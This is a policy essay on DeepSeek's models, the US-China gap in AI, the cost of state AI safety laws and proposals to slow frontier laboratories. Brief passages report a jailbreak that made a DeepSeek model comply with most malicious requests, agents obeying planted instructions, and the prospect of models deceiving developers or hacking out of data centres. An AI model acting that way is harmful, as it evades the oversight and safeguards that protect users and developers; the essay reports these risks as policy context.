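Several techniques kept the cost down. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which saves most of the arithmetic. This design is called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also compressed the model's working memory, did much of the arithmetic at low precision, and had the chips exchange data while calculating so they spent less time waiting.

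The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs and data. It also excludes salaries, because it is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly rental price.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done since a preview the previous September. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they trained it. They started from V3's base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a computer could mark. Each problem went through the same steps:

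1. The model wrote 16 answers.
2. A program scored each answer for being correct and for following the required layout.
3. Training compared each score with the group's average, then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A right answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a hard problem, where few answers are right, than on an easy one. This method also saved DeepSeek compute, because the more usual one trains a second large model to estimate how well the first should do.

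DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, without showing it how to reason. During training it began to write longer answers and go back over its own work, and its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 with more rounds of training, including about 800,000 worked examples, most of them correct answers from an earlier version of the model. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1. It did much worse than o1 on obscure factual questions, scoring 30.1 per cent against 47.0.

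DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, putting it at $294,000. That figure covers only turning V3 into R1. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the cost of any experiments. It was therefore unfair of CTV News to compare the $294,000 with the "much more" than $100 million that Sam Altman said it had cost to train OpenAI's foundation models.

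### The reaction in January 2025

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 per cent. The company lost $593 billion in value, a one-day record on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Meyer (2025) put the loss across all American stocks at over $1 trillion. DeepSeek's app had just overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store, and investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them.

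Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" and said American industry should be "laser-focused on competing to win". Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" and "a profound gift to the world". The second description is odd because he had named Chinese dominance of AI as the technology's greatest risk, though he has always favoured open models.

Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released R1. A week later, David Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Quartz). But the law firm Mintz (2025) noted that other lawmakers and companies were calling for tighter chip controls and clearer federal AI standards, and thought that DeepSeek's success cast doubt on Trump's hands-off approach.

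### What restraint was in force

The episode can be used to test each side's view against what that view implied beforehand. If American restraint was giving away the lead, the gap should have closed while American laboratories were restrained and widened again once they were not. If chip controls worked, a Chinese laboratory should have struggled to get close to the frontier, and should have fallen further behind as American companies bought more chips. If leads do not last, a Chinese version of each American advance should have appeared within months, whatever Washington did.

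The case for Sacks's claim is weak by this test. On Stanford's figures, the gap shrank sharply between January 2024 and February 2025, and Biden's order was in force for almost all of that time, but it required little of developers. It mainly required them to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. They did not need permission to train or release anything. No American laboratory had paused, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. China's regulators, by contrast, had held back Baidu's chatbot.

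An American company could have trained V3 without filing a report under the order. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. V3 had 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the order's threshold.

Trump's revocation also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The Washington Times (2025) described it as undoing government constraints on AI, so if those constraints had slowed America by several months, the lead should have started to recover. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek was still about eight months behind. Much else changed in that time, including the chip rules, so the comparison cannot prove that the order had no effect. Laboratories also tested their models voluntarily, which may have delayed them by a few weeks, but nobody has shown how a reporting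 duty could have delayed them much longer.

A better argument against restraint is that DeepSeek's releases showed the US lead over China was short, whatever had closed the gap. This supports the narrow version of the opponents' case, but it is weak evidence against requiring audits or incident reports, since the gap closed without such rules.

### Was DeepSeek unusually efficient?

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He was replying, within days, to the many people who had concluded that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He reasoned that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year, and that the American models V3 was competing with were about a year old. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two. By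 his estimate, V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train as they did.

If the older model cost *C* and costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the expected cost of V3 is *C* / (2*g*). Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $45 million, V3 should have cost $5.6 million, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure. If it means $30 million, V3 should have cost $3.75 million, so it cost more than the trend predicts.

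But Amodei's conclusion depends on the fourfold fall, which is his guess. In 2020 his own team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. That estimate leaves out hardware, and he thinks progress has since sped up. If it still held, V3's expected cost would be about $13 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend by training it for less than half that. Abiri cites a fall in the cost of matching GPT-3 that works out to a factor of 3.2 a year, which would put V3's expected cost at $7 million, slightly more than DeepSeek reported.

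Amodei ran a competitor and was campaigning for chip controls, so he had reasons to play V3 down, but his main point holds even if the numbers are fairly uncertain. DeepSeek's engineers were somewhere from as efficient as the trend to about twice as efficient, and Amodei himself called some of their work "genuine and impressive".

DeepSeek also had more resources than the headline cost suggested. According to reports that Amodei could not confirm, it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100 and H800), worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was between a third and a half of what the major American companies had. If the reports were right, V3's final run used about 4 per cent of DeepSeek's chips, leaving the rest for the experiments that the $5.576 million figure excludes.

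Cheap training also does less to close a gap in compute than it may seem to, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could use them on many more chips. Amodei expected those companies to spend the savings on better models, and investors have come to agree. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* notes that Nvidia closed at a value of $5 trillion the day DeepSeek launched its next flagship model in April 2026. That was about 70 per cent more than its value after the crash.

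### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Press reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. If DeepSeek did this, R1 would be weaker evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do by themselves.

DeepSeek's researchers told the referees who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues say they trained the base model, V3, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They admit that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly, but say they did not include such text on purpose.

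Outsiders cannot check this, because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said that he could not be completely sure, but he thinks other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 show that DeepSeek's training method probably works well enough without OpenAI's examples. o1 also showed users only its final answers, so DeepSeek could not have recorded its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore probably developed R1's reasoning itself, though the base model had learned something from OpenAI's models, at least by accident. Republic World's *US-China AI Race Heats Up As DeepSeek’s V4 Lands With Huawei Chips* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still accuse DeepSeek of building on their technology. The evidence on distillation by Chinese companies goes well beyond R1.

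Even without distillation, DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek did not have to risk its compute on finding out. Amodei says that R1 essentially replicated o1, and that this was unusually easy in early 2025 because the method was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies with a good base model could therefore produce similar models, but he predicted that they would no longer be able to once the leaders spent hundreds of millions.

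### From R1 to V4

That prediction has held up fairly well. Estimates of how far DeepSeek was behind at each release look like this:

| Model | Released | Months behind American models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 7 to 10 | Amodei's estimate |
| R1 | January 2025 | about 4, in reasoning | time since OpenAI's preview of o1 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | at least 7.5 | Epoch AI's index |
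| V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 | NIST's tests |

The methods vary, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. But R1, the model that frightened investors, stands out. People who took it as a sign that China was about to catch up were generalising from the one kind of task on which DeepSeek was closest.

In September 2025, the US government's CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In January, DeepSeek had claimed that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, but by September one of the American models matched V3.1's results for 35 per cent less on average. The two price comparisons use different models and methods, but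 they suggest that American companies, too, can catch up quickly when a Chinese company is ahead on price.

The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", so it had a political purpose, but the gaps are large. DeepSeek had copied much of the leaders' capability without copying their safeguards, and downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

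V4 arrived on 24 April 2026, more than two months later than some analysts had expected. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the eight-month estimate. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and scored every model on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released hours earlier, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. But V4 Pro was again cheap, costing less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

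The critics of racing were right that individual advances do not stay American for long. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed one. But the United States kept its overall lead, because American laboratories continued to produce new advances while DeepSeek was matching earlier ones.

The claims made by supporters of chip controls are harder to judge. In January 2025 they said that the controls had not yet had time to work, and for V3 this was true. Washington allowed sales of the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally. Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. DeepSeek does now seem to be short of chips, and Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that it "cannot buy the compute it needs". Yet it was about as far behind with V4 as with V3.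 The controls may have stopped the lag from shrinking, and loopholes in them may explain why it did not grow, but the supporters' claim becomes impossible to test if they blame loopholes every time the lag fails to grow.

DeepSeek is meanwhile moving to Chinese chips. Huawei claimed only that its chips had done some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, though some coverage presented the model as built without Nvidia. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but still struggled with the harder job of training them. The newest evidence, DeepSeek's December release of the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, also concerns running models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code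 for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, and possibly by 2027. If DeepSeek can also train its models on Huawei's chips, American chip controls will constrain it much less.

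## What safety rules cost in speed

Biden's order required little more than reports, so it is a poor guide to how far stricter rules would slow developers. Several governments have since passed such rules. A rule can slow a developer by using up money, chips and staff that would otherwise have gone into better models, or by making the developer wait. A rich company can make up for the lost resources by hiring more people and renting more chips, but it can't recover the weeks it spends waiting for an inspector.

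### The laws and their status

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier model safety. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also extends whistleblower protections. It drops SB 1047's kill switch and rigid testing regime, and gives developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 focuses on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10^26 operations.

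New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses nearly the same size thresholds as California's law but brings back the 72-hour deadline. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

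Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of whether developers comply.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Anyone who sells such a model in Europe must document it and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers for breaches in August 2026. These duties apply to Chinese companies that sell in Europe as well as to American ones, so they shift the balance between the two countries less than a purely American rule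 would.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though Trump may resist.

### What each duty makes a developer do

Developers have to spend time writing a safety framework, and complying with it can slow them further. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model could be dangerous, what they do about it, and how they protect unreleased model weights. They must comply with the framework and review it every year. But each developer writes its own, so it can choose commitments that hardly slow it down. According to the act's preamble, the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily.

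thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its real safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will make one submission for the law and another "for real". The duplicate paperwork adds work, though not much for a company of Anthropic's size. The separate framework also suggests that the law may not change much about how the company develops models.

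Testing for dangerous capabilities takes more work, because evaluators need skilled people and compute to find out whether a model can, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. New York requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a model's release, so developers don't need the state to approve the results first. They can include the summary in the system card, the technical document that usually comes with a new model. thezvi says that the major laboratories already test their models before release and bring in outside testers. The duty therefore adds little delay for them. The rule is meant for laboratories that skip testing, and it could delay one of those by several weeks.

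Incident reports should take very little time, because New York defines a reportable incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so even if the act had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in this way.

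Whistleblower protections place almost no burden on a company unless it wants to punish employees who report problems. An employee's warning might delay a release, but the problem the employee found would be the cause. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

Outside audits require enough auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give what a California Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final law left the audits out. Illinois is now introducing them three years earlier than California had planned. A shortage of auditors will make the audits expensive and perhaps lower their quality, but it should not delay a model's release as long as developers can release it before the audit is finished.

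No state law requires the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants. Anthropic's $200 million-a-year agreement with Accenture gives an idea of their price, and probably costs more than everything the state laws require combined. The evaluators will also take up employees' time, which matters more than the money if those employees are the few who understand the newest model.

The delay caused by security duties is the hardest to estimate. California and New York require developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but neither law sets a minimum standard. A company that wants good security may have to delay training to get it. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect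 the model's weights better and improve its alignment. The company has also moved dozens of people from technical teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

This is the clearest statement by a developer that a safety measure has delayed training, and no law required the delay. Amodei said a security incident did not cause it, but outsiders can't check whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway.

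New York's registration rule is the closest thing to a permit in these state laws. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety, so a competent legal department can prepare it long before training ends.

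### Alexander's estimate

In 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the combined cost of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. He started with testing. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another testing non-profit, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it would pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most about a thousandth of the total.

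People at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and chips that report their location. If, without the rules, America could train a model ten times as big as China's best, a 2 per cent rise in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times as big (10 / 1.02). Astral Codex Ten calls this difference "too small to matter".

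Alexander also says that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, and *T* is the time that tenfold is worth, a rule that adds a fraction *c* to training costs shortens the lead by *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*). That gives the following results:

| Added to training costs | Compute advantage left | Lead lost if tenfold is worth one year | Lead lost if tenfold is worth two years |
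|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.9 times | 1.6 days | 3 days |
| 2 per cent | 9.8 times | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10 per cent | 9.1 times | 15 days | 30 days |
| 100 per cent | 5 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |

The Institute for Progress estimates that a doubling is worth about 3.25 months, which implies a similar delay of just under three days for a 2 per cent cost. America's lead is probably six to eight months, so either delay would leave almost all of it intact.

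Alexander considers what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low, so that each rule added 10 per cent to the cost of training, and ten such rules followed. Together they would double the cost, which on his assumptions would use up between half and nearly all of the present lead. He admits that this could tip a close race. The argument that rules accumulate is therefore sound in principle, but it applies only if rules become far more numerous or far more expensive than those any American state has passed.

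His percentage also applies only to the largest companies. Testing that costs $25 million is 0.1 per cent of a $25 billion training budget, but it is 5 per cent of the revenue of a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. Smaller developers of frontier models are exempt from most of the requirements. In New York they still have to report incidents and publish a basic description of each model, but they don't need a safety framework or risk summaries.

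### What the estimate leaves out

The 1 per cent figure is a guess that a few unnamed people made before any of these laws took effect. SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, yet no frontier developer appears to have published what compliance cost it or named a model that the law delayed. Companies that lobbied against state laws have good reason to publicise a bad example, so their silence is mild evidence that the burden is low. But most of the opposition came before the laws passed, and a company might not want to publicise that it has trouble complying.

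The laboratories' figure includes staff time and delay, but only as money. If the people who write the risk assessments would otherwise have fixed the next training run, a percentage of the budget understates the loss. Anthropic's staff transfers indicate this loss better than its legal bills do.

The effect of legal uncertainty is even harder to measure. New York's law uses phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a nervous company might hold back a model while lawyers argue about what such phrases mean. The act limits this danger by excusing reasonable statements made in good faith, letting developers redact trade secrets, and giving private citizens no right to sue under it. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so ten violations could cost at most $28 million, about as much as Alexander's testing budget. The Trump administration's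 legal attack on state AI laws adds some uncertainty, because developers cannot know which laws will survive.

In 2025, OpenAI and Ted Cruz complained mainly about conflicting state laws. So far the laws overlap more than they conflict. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's normal 15-day deadline, and the two states define a large developer in nearly the same way. New York can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Fifty states could still pass laws that conflict more, and Amodei's plan would not prevent that, because it lets states set stricter rules than Congress.

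The biggest omission from Alexander's estimate is a rule that makes developers wait for permission, which supporters of regulation increasingly want. SB 53 was meant to lead to further rules. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the law's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. Amodei, who used to advocate a federal transparency standard, now says it is time for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which would block the release of models that fail safety tests. Critics who feared that reporting duties would lead to stronger ones were right about that.

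How much an approval system slows developers depends on how long the regulator takes. Abiri gives several examples, mostly to show that regulators can be quick. Britain's AI Security Institute aims to complete its tests in 30 days. China's regulators cleared most of the leading Chinese models within weeks once the paperwork was standardised, though Baidu had to wait about six months for its chatbot. In the United States, the median time to approve a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012, but even 9.9 months is longer than the American lead in AI. A 30-day review would be tolerable, and a developer could spend the month working on its next model.

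### Whether rules can speed developers up

Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation. His most relevant evidence comes from a pilot of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of guidelines for companies. He reports that 67 per cent of the participating companies said it streamlined their internal reviews. But the framework is voluntary, so companies that expected it to be a nuisance could decline to take part. A smoother review also saves a developer days at most, unless the review was delaying the model.

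His European evidence is weaker than it looks. AI investment in Europe grew by 80 per cent in 2024 despite the AI Act, matching growth in less regulated markets. But the Act only became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The 2024 figures therefore can't show what it costs to comply with the rules, only that investors did not panic about them in advance.

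Most of the remaining evidence comes from other industries. Financial start-ups that joined a British "regulatory sandbox", where they tried out products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15 per cent more money and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. Investors may have taken a place in the sandbox as a sign of quality, and OpenAI does not need such a sign to find investors. California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles helped Tesla by creating demand for what it made. A comparable AI rule would create demand for safety testing, which might make the tests better and cheaper but wouldn't make frontier models more capable.

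Abiri's examples show that regulated industries can keep innovating and that badly designed rules do more harm than well-designed ones, but they don't show that audits or incident reports will help American laboratories stay ahead of China.

Alexander's better argument is that some rules could help America in the race itself. Security that stops an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also makes it harder for Chinese spies to hack in, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Preventing the theft of even one frontier model could easily save America more time than the three to six days that a 2 per cent cost would take away. Rules that only make companies describe their security will do less than rules that make them improve it. Alexander also thinks that light rules now could prevent an accident that would provoke much heavier ones. That is plausible, though it depends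 on the light rules preventing accidents.

### Rules for the people who use AI

The laws above apply to a handful of companies, but Colorado's 2024 AI act was aimed mainly at the far larger number of organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. As Alexander describes it, a school, hospital or business using AI this way would have to assess every year whether its system discriminated, tell the people affected about the AI and how it worked, and give them a chance to appeal.

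A frontier developer tests a model once for the benefit of all its customers, but under a rule like Colorado's, every customer has to do its own paperwork. If, hypothetically, 500,000 organisations each spent $2,000 a year on it, the total would be $1 billion, 40 times the amount Alexander assumes for testing at a frontier laboratory. Some would decide that using the AI was not worth the paperwork. Alexander expects small businesses and non-profits to suffer most, and thinks some markets could end up with one dominant supplier that has a good legal team.

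This would hardly change American models' lead. It could matter more in the economic competition that worries Prasad and Welch, because a model raises productivity only if people use it. China's AI+ Initiative aims largely to get AI into use, and Alexander thinks China is most likely to win on applications. Anyone who wants America to stay ahead therefore has more reason to worry about a badly written rule for hospitals than about a safety report from OpenAI.

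The size of the effect is unknown, however. Colorado's legislators were worried enough to postpone the act from February to June 2026 before it had taken effect, so there was no early record of how it affected adoption. Rules for users also protect people from different harms than rules for developers do. For example, auditing a frontier model for bioweapons risk doesn't help someone rejected by a faulty hiring program. People may also be more willing to use AI in medicine or hiring if they can appeal its mistakes, which would offset some of the lost adoption.

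### Compared with chip exports

All these losses look small beside the effect of Washington's decisions on chip exports. Alexander cites a projection that free exports would have cut America's advantage in newly added compute from 10 times to about twice. If that ratio eventually applied to all of the two countries' compute, America would lose about 8 to 17 months of its lead by his conversion, some 80 times the loss from a 2 per cent rise in training costs. The loss would take years to build up, but even a tenth of it would be several times larger than the loss from every safety rule he considered.

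Alexander therefore finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also want to sell China more chips. He names David Sacks, who worked to loosen the export controls. Sacks could answer that sales keep China dependent on American technology, and someone who accepts that can consistently oppose both safety rules and export controls. But if requiring incident reports would endanger the American lead, large exports of advanced chips very likely would too.

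## What would happen if US laboratories slowed down

Filing reports delays a laboratory by a few days, but much of the 2026 debate was about measures that could delay it by months. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as IFP recounts. ChinaTalk later asked what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones slowed down. It concluded that a slowdown would endanger the American lead less than is commonly assumed, mainly because Chinese laboratories would have less American work to follow. This strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.

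### Ways to slow a laboratory

ChinaTalk builds on proposals by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options:

1. Stop temporarily. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
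2. Set quotas. At least 70 per cent of compute would go to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
3. Restrict automated research. Companies could use AI systems in their research only if those systems had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the risk. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below, say, 1 per cent a month.

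The group sees the stop as a temporary measure until the quotas or the nine-month rule is ready. It likes the risk cap best but thinks the cap would be the hardest option to run well.

Under the quotas, companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. Inspectors would not have to decide which experiments are really about safety, because a company that used the compute set aside for safety to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But some of those competitors are in China. The group accepts that publishing all American research would be unwise without an international deal, and it would let safety researchers keep some details secret.

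Companies could also cheat on the quotas, for example by selling compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would put auditors inside the companies to check.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on each company's research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. A government could raise or lower all three as evidence came in. IFP wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and to act only if companies cross those thresholds. Compute and staff would then move to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely.

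Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means. Opponents can therefore attack supporters for policies those supporters don't want, and supporters can claim benefits that no real rule would deliver. ChinaTalk deals with this by considering two broad cases: limits on what goes into the models and delays in releasing them.

### What a compute cut would cost

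IFP's estimates (16 times the compute, worth 13 months, of which distillation recovers 6.5) make it possible to work an example. Suppose every doubling of compute is worth the same 3.25 months, China's compute stays as it is, and the American laboratories keep a share *s* of theirs. If fast-following is worth *F* months to China, then

American lead = 3.25 × log₂(16*s*) − *F*

With *F* fixed at 6.5 months, halving American compute cuts the lead from 6.5 months to 3.25, and cutting it to a quarter removes the lead. These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions and are not a forecast.

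One of the assumptions can't be right for large cuts. With American compute at a quarter, the formula puts the two countries level, yet it still gives China 6.5 months for following a country that is no longer ahead. A more sensible assumption is that fast-following always recovers half of the lead that compute alone would produce, as it does in IFP's estimate for today. The benefit to China then shrinks as there is less to copy:

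| American compute kept | Advantage over China | Lead if *F* stays at 6.5 months | Lead if fast-following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | none | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 times | China leads by 3.25 months | 1.6 months |

When *F* shrinks, halving American compute shortens the American lead by only 1.6 months. This estimate probably fits a long slowdown better than a short one, because Chinese laboratories would still have more than six months of American progress to match on the day of the cut and could follow almost as fast as before for a while.

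ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to shrink America's lead by "a chunk" but not eliminate it. The arithmetic supports this for a halving, whether or not *F* shrinks. But the AI Futures Project's quotas are much harsher. The group assumes that some safety research would also make models more capable, so that about 10 per cent of compute would effectively go into capabilities. If a company now spends 60 per cent of its compute on research and training (an illustrative figure), this would be a sixfold cut. America would keep a lead of 2.3 months if *F* shrinks, and would trail by almost two months if it doesn't.

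The effect also depends on how the government writes the limit. If a rule halved American compute but then let it grow as fast as China's, American laboratories would lose a fixed number of months, whereas under a cap that never rose they would keep losing time. If Chinese compute doubled every year, an American laboratory under such a cap would lose up to another 3.25 months each year. Laboratories with less compute also run fewer experiments and so find fewer algorithmic improvements. That loss accumulates too, though Chinese laboratories would have fewer American discoveries to borrow.

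The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States currently leads China by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American laboratories stopped completely. This implies that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its normal speed during the stop. At half speed, a six-month American pause would shorten the lead by three months, compared with six if China kept its normal speed. The group doesn't show how it arrived at a year, so the figure is an informed guess.

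### Limits on automated research

The nine-month rule would let American laboratories keep all their chips, and therefore their advantage in compute, but would make them do research with older AI. ChinaTalk estimates, allowing for unreleased models, that China's best models are about as good as the ones American laboratories had nine months ago. The best AI that American laboratories could legally use for research would therefore be about as good as China's best, and America would lose its advantage in automated research.

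How much US laboratories would lose under this rule depends on whether AI is speeding up research, and IFP finds that the evidence conflicts. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. The AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because laboratories would lose little by following it if automated research adds little.

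Some supporters want an even milder limit. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate", according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. IFP also thinks that paced automated research could improve AI much faster than current research does. If so, American laboratories would still progress faster than they do now, though more slowly than they could. To gain on them, China would have to speed up by automating its own research, with far fewer chips.

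### Holding finished models back

Delaying a model's release has a different effect from slowing down, because development continues. ChinaTalk puts the true gap at nine months, which is the public gap of seven months plus the two months that American laboratories hold their models back.

Suppose all American laboratories hold each new model for eight months before release instead of two. If Chinese laboratories keep advancing as before, the true gap stays at nine months but the public gap shrinks to one, so Chinese models would look almost as good as American ones. If the lack of new models to copy sets China back by six months, the true gap grows to 15 months and the public gap stays at seven. With a three-month setback, the true gap would be 12 months and the public gap four.

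ChinaTalk's example is close to the six-month setback. If fast-following is worth about six months to China and new American models arrive six months later, China loses about six months of new models to learn from. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research and could keep learning from older American models. But none of these cases shrinks the true gap. A delay could do that only if it hurt the American laboratories, for example by cutting their revenue.

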